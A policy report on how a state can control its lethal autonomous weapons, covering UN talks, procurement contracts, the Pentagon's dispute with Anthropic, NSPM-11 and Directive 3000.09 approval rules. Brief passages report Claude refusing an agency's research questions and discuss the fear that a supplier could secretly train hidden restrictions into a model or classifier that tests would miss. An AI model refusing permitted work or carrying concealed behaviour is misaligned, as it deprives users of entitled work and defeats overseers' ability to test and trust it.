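# How far a state can control its own lethal autonomous weapons

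## What a state can control, and at which points

A lethal autonomous weapon is one that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks a target without further human action. Armed forces have owned some kinds for decades. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) reports that armed forces are now building autonomous functions into more of their systems, and that public information does not always show how much a person was involved in a given attack. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in August 2026 experts knew of no confirmed use of a fully autonomous weapon directly against people. Activists cited in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, say that drones able to strike independently have already appeared in some conflict zones.

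A state does not approve each attack by its lethal autonomous weapons, so it has to limit them by other means, such as contracts, tests and orders. How much these can limit a weapon depends first on what kind of weapon it is.

### Three kinds of weapon

The most widely used definition comes from the US Department of Defense, whose policy *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". The department, which the present administration calls the Department of War, first issued the policy in 2012. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the philosophers Lundgren and Wood call this the "standard" view and find that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch share it. The definition does not require artificial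 intelligence. A purely mechanical device can qualify, and a landmine does on the wording alone, though the department excludes mines from its policy.

Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. It homes in on radar transmissions. Its crew chooses the area and the kinds of radar to attack, but nobody chooses the particular transmitter it hits.

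A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Its software may still track the target, time the shot and steer the final approach. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have AI that takes over for the last 500 metres. Such a drone is semi-autonomous if the pilot has already selected the target, even if the pilot can do little in those last seconds.

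Whether the operator or the software selects a weapon's target depends on what counts as selecting. The US Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a model of tank. An operator who sends a weapon against one column on one road has therefore selected the target, while one who sends it against any tank of a certain model has left the selection to the software. Officials and scholars still disagree about whether some real weapons select their own targets.

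An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets by itself, but its operator can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The Pentagon still classifies such a weapon as autonomous. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots at missiles approaching a ship, can detect, track and fire on its own, while a sailor at a console can stop it.

Diplomats and journalists often describe the same differences in terms of a loop, the cycle of finding a target, choosing it and firing. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot attack until someone has chosen the target, "on the loop" if the weapon attacks unless someone stops it, and "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene after activation. Directive 3000.09 uses none of these phrases. The last is a little misleading, because a person still decided to launch the weapon, where to send it and what it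 should look for.

### What the software settles alone

An invented loitering munition illustrates the division of labour. A crew launches it towards an area of 100 square kilometres, where it searches for armoured vehicles for 30 minutes. When its software classifies an object as an armoured vehicle, the munition attacks without human approval. It is autonomous because "armoured vehicles" is a class of target rather than a specific group. It would be operator-supervised if it had a radio link and a stop button that the operator could use in time.

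Before launch, people set the area, the half-hour window, the class of target, the warhead and the software version. After launch, the software alone determines which object the munition attacks, when, and where within the area. The person who activated the munition may not know any of these in advance.

Suppose the search area is a square, ten kilometres on each side. A bus travelling at 40 kilometres an hour crosses it in 15 minutes, so the traffic inside could change completely twice during the half-hour search. The commander's information about who is there dates from the launch. The commander therefore approves every strike the weapon might make in that half hour, anywhere in the square, on anything the software identifies as an armoured vehicle. That includes a strike on a combine harvester if the software misidentifies it as a tank. The people who could have ruled out that strike were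 those who trained the software, tested it, set the search area or decided to launch at harvest time. People therefore exercise most of their control over an autonomous weapon before launch.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. A clock and satellite positioning can largely enforce these limits, at least where nobody is jamming the signal. No comparable instrument can confirm that the munition has found the right object. Even correctly identifying an armoured vehicle may not be enough, because some are ambulances, which the law of war protects.

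### The control points

A state can act on the example munition at nine points, roughly in this order:

1. In the contract, the defence ministry sets out what the company must deliver, which uses the company may rule out and who may alter the software.
2. At approval, senior officials decide whether the armed forces may develop the weapon, and later whether they may field it, which means making it available for operational use.
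3. In the legal review, which Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of the states party to it, lawyers examine whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully.
4. In testing, evaluators measure how often the software picks the right object and look for the conditions in which it stops doing so.
5. In their orders, including the rules of engagement that govern when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons, commanders set the limits of the mission.
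6. During supervision, an operator watches the weapon and stops it, if there is a working link and enough time.
7. When the software changes, officials decide whether the old tests and approvals still cover the new version.
8. In an investigation, the armed forces find out why the weapon struck what it struck and who answers for it.
9. In outside oversight, legislators and auditors check whether the officials did any of this.

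Five of the nine come before launch. Only supervision happens while the munition is in the air, and the other three can affect only later launches. The order is less strict in practice. The Pentagon requires approval once before formal development and again before fielding, with much of the testing in between. Mistakes at one stage also carry over into later ones. If an evaluator has tested the munition only in open desert, the commander gets an error rate that is a poor guide to how it will perform in farmland, and may have no way of knowing that.

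### Why the work falls to each state

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires those who fight to distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. It applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others, but its duties fall on people and institutions. According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*, the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) considered, as a possible basis for consensus, that the law binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines", and that they must apply it through a responsible chain of command. The commander who launches the example munition can therefore break a legal duty, and so can the state that supplied it without finding out what it does.

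No treaty deals specifically with lethal autonomous weapons. States are discussing one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement to which they add protocols on particular kinds of weapons, such as incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ran in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to the early hours of 21 November. The parties gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument, the Los Angeles Times reported, but did not commit to binding rules. The group must also recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said at the closing press conference that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reported. The ICRC (2026) regretted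 that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

Most governments wanted more than they got. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a new protocol within a year. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, had voted 163 to 5 to call for negotiations, with 9 abstentions. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, lists the five as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. It also reports that in a working paper of 4 November the United States argued for a non-binding text because states could revise it as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. The United States added that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a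 need for new legal limits.

Countries split across the usual alliances. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, citing the Guardian, reports that China, which had abstained in October, and Iran said they supported a protocol or were open to one, while Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement.

Russia probably led the opposition to the stronger wording, though the evidence is uneven. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing Swiss broadcasting, reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni, said only that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, names Russia and says that "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared from the draft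 between 2:00 and 3:30 on the last morning. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but the Guardian also reports that Russia led the opposition.

The expert group will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028, and any party can then refuse a binding text. A protocol would bind only the states that joined it. The protocol on blinding lasers, adopted in 1995, had 111 parties in May 2026.

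Much of what the experts have agreed is work for national authorities. The group's chair told a United Nations meeting that it had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The report includes measures for complying with humanitarian law. As 日本時事新聞 summarises them, states should limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and make it possible, where feasible, to deactivate the weapon. They should also guard against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too readily. National authorities, rather than an international body, will have to write each of these measures into a contract, a test plan or an order.

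### Two standards of human control

Governments and campaigners disagree about how much human control is enough. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department does not tie this phrase to any particular human action, so it does not require that someone approve each target, watch the weapon or be able to recall it. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the mission, and the department's own officials judge whether a design meets the standard.

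Many states and campaigners favour a stricter standard, "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) defines a killer robot as a weapon that selects and engages targets without such control. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, urged the expert group to write rules that would keep meaningful human control over the use of force. "Meaningful" needs defining as much as "appropriate" does, and the standard's supporters have not agreed on a definition. But the standard shifts the argument from what a design permits to what a person actually controls when force is used.

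The expert group looked for words that both sides could accept. The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025) uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines terms from each. States can still interpret such language very differently. Turkey said at the 2026 talks, according to a United Nations transcript, that references to control and human judgment in the group's final report create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

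The two standards can lead to different judgements about the example munition. A Pentagon official could decide that its use met the American standard if the commander understood the software, knew the area and had good reason to choose that square and that half hour. Someone who insists on meaningful human control would want to know whether the commander could foresee what the munition would hit, and could stop it. That would be hard to show when the area is 100 square kilometres and the munition has no stop button.

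Yet the munition's choice of target would not by itself put it under the bans that the stricter side proposes. The ICRC (2026) wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and to limit the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. It would also prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable. Whether the munition falls under that ban depends on how its software behaves over real terrain, and the state that owns it is the one that can find out.

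## Control over the companies that write the software

The state that owns the example munition can learn how its software behaves over farmland only if it can examine that software. A private company will usually have written it, so the contract has to give the state the means to examine it. A defence ministry has the most bargaining power before it signs, because it cannot easily change suppliers once the army has trained its crews on one company's weapon and filled its depots with it.

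### What a contract can secure

An evaluator can learn more about why a weapon like this misidentifies targets from its training data than from its source code. An engineer can read in the code how the munition keeps time and turns back at the edge of the search area, but not why the classifier, the part that sorts armoured vehicles from everything else, mistakes a combine harvester for a tank. The classifier learned from pictures, and what it learned is stored in millions of numbers, called weights, that nobody can read as rules. If the company used 40,000 pictures of armoured vehicles and 300 of farm machinery, the evaluator can start by checking whether the shortage of farm pictures caused the error.

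Companies guard their code and data because a rival could use them to build the same product, so a ministry usually has to pay extra to get them. If a ministry has $50 million and munitions are $50,000 each, it can buy 1,000 of them, or 800 if it also pays the company $10 million for the code, the weights and the training data. An official may have good military reasons to prefer the full 1,000, but the ministry will then depend on what the company chooses to tell it about the classifier.

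A right to test the software should cost less, and testing often reveals more. Evaluators need permission to run the software outside the weapon, thousands of times, on pictures the company has never seen. If the contract allows only trials that the company arranges, the company can choose conditions in which its software performs well. With a right to modify the software, the ministry could also add its own pictures of harvesters to the training data and retrain the classifier. It would need its own engineers to do this, and few companies will guarantee software that someone else has altered.

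Audit rights let officials find out who labelled the training pictures and which subcontractors supplied the parts. Auditors can also compare a digital fingerprint of the software in a delivered munition with that of the version evaluators tested. If the two differ, someone changed the software in between. The company will charge for the staff time that audits take, and audits may slow deliveries.

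A state has to choose between speed and control when it decides who can install software updates. A company that can send new software straight to the munitions can correct the harvester mistake overnight, but it can just as quickly introduce a new mistake into weapons that officials approved in an earlier form. If only the armed forces can install updates, munitions in the depot keep the known fault until the forces have tested the fix.

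A software company can disable a weapon by letting a one-year licence lapse, or by blocking access to a server that the crew's planning software must reach before each launch. These controls are easy to overlook because they may not look like an off switch. Evaluators can test for both by disconnecting the system from the company's network, setting its clock past the licence's expiry date and trying to plan a mission.

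### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, argued publicly over which uses of its software a company may forbid. Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model, which is a general-purpose system that writes, analyses and, with access to other software, carries out tasks by itself. Such a model would probably not steer the example munition in its last seconds, but a force might use one to help choose targets or direct many weapons at once.

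The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

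The Pentagon already had most of the other contract terms a careful buyer would want. Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Any update had to be a complete new version, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested before it replaced the old one. Anthropic also could not see what military users typed. It therefore had no technical means of enforcing its two prohibitions, which Judge Lin called a "purely contractual limit".

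In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. It said both limits came from its knowledge of how its own models fail, and that it did not want to second-guess operations. But it also told the court that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", a moral objection that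 would still apply if the models became more reliable.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called the concerns "understandable". He added that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. His under secretary for research, Emil Michael, later wrote that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon also denied wanting what Anthropic refused. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", WFMD reported. That wording does not rule out the example munition, since the commander who launches it is involved.

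At the February meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin pointed out that the first threat treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. On 3 March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. It then gave its offices 180 days to remove the software. On 4 March Michael was still emailing Amodei about a contract, and wrote that he thought they were "very close".

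OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a memo to staff, which the news site The Information published and the court order describes, Amodei said the deal included a "safety layer" and dismissed it as "safety theater". He had an obvious interest in criticizing a competitor's contract. If the layer is a safeguard in the software, as its name suggests, the two companies chose different kinds of limit. Anthropic relied on contract terms and might never have learned of a breach. A software safeguard can work even if the customer breaks the contract, but it can also block a mission that the contract allows.

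### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in California over one designation and in Washington over the other, and got opposite results. The California case depended on a law about the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that this law covers covert acts, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. By then the government had dropped its argument that Anthropic could access deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin set the designation aside and found that officials had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

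The statute in the Washington case is worded more broadly and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. On 25 September the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

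The majority relied partly on two incidents described in Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a possible military operation would breach its terms. Neither is strong evidence that a military model would fail in combat. The first incident appears to have involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Judge Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The second appears to be one Lin also described, in which an executive asked about Claude's use in an operation. Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

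The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, because the wording differs, but they conflict on motive. The majority, in an opinion that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces at length, notes that the Pentagon tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when contract talks collapsed. Lin answered that the Pentagon had tolerated the contract restrictions for just as long, and acted the day after Amodei criticised it in public. Both are right about the dates, but Michael's friendly email of 4 March fits Lin's reading better, since an official who believed the company to be a saboteur would hardly have been close to signing with it.

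The dissenting judge in Washington, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces terms it dislikes. The National Law Review suggests that even ordinary commercial features may be grounds for designation, such as a supplier's ability to cut off a customer who has not paid or to send out updates.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. No decision had emerged by early December. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid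 contractors to use it in their work for the department. The Washington ruling does not extend the ban to the rest of the federal government.

### The supplier clauses of NSPM-11

While both cases were pending, President Trump turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), of 5 June, applies to the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. (It also gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09.)

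Section 2(c) directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to alter it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording is unclear about whether approval would excuse only alterations or the other acts too. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) applies "without prior approval" to disabling and degrading as well.

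The requirement concerns "capability". Agencies may meet it "through contractual clauses or other means", but a clause can only forbid a company to use a back door, and closing the back door takes engineering. For the example munition, the ministry would have to hold the keys that authorise updates, run the planning software on its own servers and refuse any licence that expires. It is less clear whether a restriction on use, like Anthropic's, falls under section 2(c), since it does not physically prevent anything. This question may rarely matter at the Pentagon, because Hegseth's January order already requires suppliers to allow any lawful use.

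The clause has a drawback that its drafters do not mention. A company may discover after delivery that its classifier mistakes harvesters for tanks, but under section 2(c) it should have no power to disable or correct the munitions by itself. A ministry that takes that power away should therefore require the company to report such faults at once, and should name an official who can ground the weapon the same day. Otherwise, a fault may go uncorrected because the officials who can act do not know about it.

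Section 3(b) requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with section 2. They may end a contract for default, which treats the company as having failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. An agency head may grant a waiver of up to a year where national security requires it, and must report it in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The memorandum does not require a report to Congress, and it does not settle whether an agency can renew a waiver. An agency that relies on one company for something it cannot replace will presumably want to renew its waiver.

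The same memorandum blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and tells agencies to buy from several. Having several suppliers may give the state more control than threatening to terminate a contract, since that threat is credible only if another company can take over the work. But each additional supplier adds a classifier that makes its own mistakes and that evaluators have to test.

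### Second check or private veto

Supporters of limits set by suppliers argue that these limits give the public a second check on the state. The people who trained a model often know its weaknesses before any official does, and they do not report to the generals who want the weapon soon. If a company refuses to sell, officials also have to defend a use they might otherwise have adopted quietly.

An "all lawful uses" clause restricts the Pentagon only as much as the law does. No treaty bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on them, but it could not lift Anthropic's contract restriction on autonomous warfare by itself.

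Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude were a weak check on the Pentagon. The company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it could exert pressure only when the contract came up for negotiation. When it did, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. If other companies don't insist on the same limit, it will restrain a state for only about as long as it takes to switch suppliers. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to do so.

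Critics object that such limits let unelected people make decisions about the use of force. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argued more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the armed forces face "operational uncertainty" if a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

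The best evidence for this view is a sworn declaration by Michael. He recalled Anthropic's leaders saying at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its prohibitions. If the two sides had agreed to that, an executive would have been deciding on a particular use of force during an operation. But Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy, and Amodei had said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

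The objection is therefore sound against only some limits. If a company announces before the sale that its classifier is unfit for hunting vehicles on farmland, officials can plan around that or buy something else, and they still make every decision on force. They no longer do if a commander has to telephone the company before using force. In practice, they also lose full control under any limit, however early the company announces it, when no other company can supply the product.

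Limits that a company has trained into the software are harder to judge. By the time of the Washington appeal, these had become the Pentagon's main worry. Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* quotes Anthropic's summary of the Pentagon's new argument, which was that Anthropic might secretly build in restrictions before delivery that the department's tests would miss. Nothing in the California record suggested that Anthropic planned this, but the problem is real. Judge Lin observed that many defence suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update undetected. The company behind the example munition could train it to ignore vehicles with a certain marking, and evaluators who never tried that marking would not find out. A ministry can require suppliers to disclose every such restriction in writing, but if a supplier is dishonest, the ministry has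 only its own tests to rely on.

### Software and weapons beyond the contract

Some components of an autonomous weapon have no supplier for the state to bargain with. NSPM-11 encourages agencies to adapt open-source AI, which anyone can download. A ministry that builds a munition's classifier on such a model can inspect it, retrain it and run it on its own machines, and no supplier can switch it off. In that respect, an open model gives the state more control than most contracts would. But the ministry's opponents can download the same model and study its mistakes, and no government can recall the copies if the model turns out to work well in weapons.

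Commercial parts can also carry software that the ministry has never seen. A drone maker may buy its cameras, radios and flight controllers from ordinary electronics firms, as Ukraine's wartime makers often do. Congress wrote the statute in the California case to address this danger, because it worried in 2010 about counterfeit or malicious code in a globalised industry. The statute lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers of information technology for sensitive systems, including equipment that forms an integral part of a weapon. But officials have to know who made a part to use that power, and the prime contractor may know only the wholesaler.

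Exporting a weapon gives another government control over its use. The seller can make the buyer promise to use the munition only for defence or not to resell it, but the buyer's commanders will decide where and when to use it. The seller could keep some technical control, such as a lock that prevents launches outside an agreed region or a licence that expires unless the seller renews it each year. NSPM-11 directs American agencies not to leave that kind of control with a company, and a foreign buyer has the same reasons to refuse it.

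An opponent can obtain the software without any agreement by capturing a weapon. If a force launches 200 munitions in a month and one in twenty comes down without exploding, ten are left on the ground, some of them in territory the opponent holds, and the opponent needs only one. Encryption helps, as does a circuit that erases the memory on impact, but both add cost, and the crash may break the circuit before it works. An opponent who extracts the classifier can test decoys against it in a workshop until one works, or install it in its own munitions.

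## Senior approval of autonomous weapons in the United States

In the United States, certain autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three senior officials again before fielding. The Department of Defense sets out this review in Directive 3000.09, and the latest public version is from 2023. The review is in addition to the tests and legal examination that other weapons go through.

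### Which weapons need senior review

The directive includes a flow chart of four questions for the offices that manage a weapon's development. If the answer to any question is yes, the weapon needs only the ordinary approvals.

1. Does an earlier senior approval already cover the weapon, or will the armed forces use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks equipment, not people, to defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks?
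3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks equipment to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels?
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a radio jammer does?

If every answer is no, the weapon goes to senior review. If the officials refuse approval, the armed forces may not develop or field the weapon.

The chart shortens paragraph 1.2.d, which lists the four exemptions in full, and a program office should read both. Under the full text, a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt only if the armed forces do not intend it to work autonomously in any of its modes. Scharre (2023), who led the Pentagon group that drafted the original directive in 2012, points out in *NOTEWORTHY* that this condition was new in 2023. The condition matters for air-defence systems such as the Army's Patriot, which have several modes with different degrees of autonomy.

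The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is the loosest. A weapon that protects a crewed ship is exempt only for local defence against sudden or massed attacks, but Scharre notes that neither limit applies if the ship has no crew. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" it. In his example, a robot dog carrying supplies and an automatic cannon approaches enemy tanks and fights them, although no senior official has approved the cannon. The rule that such a weapon may attack only equipment would not protect the people inside the tanks.

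Before 2023, Scharre explains, a weapon could pass through the Pentagon's purchasing system without anyone having to ask whether it needed senior review. The directive now requires the purchasing rules to make officials record why a weapon is exempt from that review, once before formal development and again before fielding. An inspector can therefore begin by requesting those two records.

### Three weapons on the chart

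The US Navy's Phalanx gun is autonomous in its automatic mode, but it needs no senior review because a sailor can stop it, it fires at equipment, and it protects a crewed ship against attacks that leave very little time to respond. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) confirms that the gun is exempt. Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, adds that the Navy has had the gun since 1980 and recently used it against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea.

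The exemption covers the gun only when it is used to defend the ship. The directive forbids commanders to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption without specific approval, so an admiral would need that approval to use the gun to hunt patrol boats off an enemy harbour.

The 2023 text also exempts defences that an operator supervises remotely over a network. The 2012 version required people on site, who could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. Breaking Defense points out that a weapon could now keep firing after the network fails, when the remote operator cannot see what it is doing or stop it.

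A homing missile can be semi-autonomous even though nobody controls it after launch. Suppose a pilot picks out one enemy aircraft and fires a missile whose seeker, the sensor in its nose, switches on halfway there. The pilot has selected the target, so the answer to question 1 is yes. The seeker may not be able to tell that aircraft from another that strays into view. Under the directive, the missile still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will see only the selected target when it switches on. If the pilot instead fires the same missile into a stretch of sky where bombers might turn up, nobody has selected a target. A missile the Air Force intends to use this way is autonomous and needs senior review.

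The example munition qualifies for none of the four exemptions from senior approval. Its crew selects a class of target rather than a "specific target group", it has no stop button, it is used to attack, not defend, and it kills. Adding a stop button would not exempt it, because it would still not be defensive.

However, a change in the instructions might exempt the munition from senior approval. Suppose the army orders crews to launch it only at a column of tanks that a scout has reported. The unchanged software still attacks any armoured vehicle it finds, but the program office can now argue that the munition is semi-autonomous because the operator selects a specific target group. The argument fails if the army also intends to use the munition for open-ended searches, but only the army knows its intentions.

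Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, which can apparently carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. The article concludes that the military reportedly uses the Altius as a semi-autonomous weapon, though it could be an autonomous one.

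Just Security also describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that it spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one.

Whether the munition attacks the intended column depends heavily on the age of the sighting. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour can be 10 kilometres away in any direction after 20 minutes, so the column could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres, three times the area that the example munition searches. An order to attack "that column" is by then an order to attack any tank in the district. After only one minute, the circle covers less than one square kilometre, and the munition will probably find the right column if it finds anything.

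A program office that calls such a munition semi-autonomous should therefore have to state how old a sighting can be for a crew to launch on it, and the munition should search no further than the tanks could have driven in that time. The directive requires neither. If the training manual or the launch orders name a type of vehicle and an area but no particular formation, the army is using an autonomous weapon, regardless of the exemption record.

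### What the officials have to verify

Three officials must all approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Two of them are the same each time: the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking American military officer. Before development, the third is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, now Emil Michael, who also negotiated with Anthropic. Before fielding, the third is the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees purchasing.

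Formal development begins after a program has matured its technology and reduced its technical risks. Much of the weapon exists only on paper at that point, so the officials mostly examine designs and plans, whereas before fielding they look for results.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators appropriate levels of judgment | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls and the training allow it |
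| Time and area | The weapon will stay within limits that match the commander's intent, or break off or ask | No separate check |
| Risk to anything that is not a target | The design and the planned use take account of it | No separate check |
| Failure and tampering | The design reduces the likelihood and the consequences | Safeguards are in place, and so is a system for noticing changes in surroundings, data or use |
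| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Operators | No separate check | Training is adequate, and operators can understand the controls and switch functions on and off |
| The Pentagon's AI principles | Plans exist for following them | Use of the AI will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished the full review |

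*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published before the 2023 revision, calls this process "incredibly rigorous", while Horowitz calls it a "simple checklist" of things that any weapon should satisfy. Horowitz's description fits the text better, because the list, though long, sets no numerical standard. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, so officials could approve the example munition whether it struck the wrong object once in 500 attacks or once in 50. The directive does require the research under secretary to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, which Scharre expects to help settle how safe a weapon has to be.

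Before development, officials check that the design keeps the weapon within its limits on time and area and accounts for risks to bystanders. The list for fielding repeats neither check, which leaves two blanks in the table. The directive's general rules still require tests to give "sufficient confidence" about the time and area limits. A careful official would ask for those results before fielding, even though the list doesn't require it, because the design may have changed several times in the years since development was approved.

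The officials rely on their staffs and on the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group rather than examining the software themselves. The group includes testers, lawyers, AI specialists and officers from the Joint Staff. If the evaluators tested the example munition only in open desert and nobody in the group notices, the three officials will approve a weapon that meets every requirement on the list but attacks combine harvesters.

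KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives some evidence of how the AI principles are applied in practice. It describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO questioned officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines on responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

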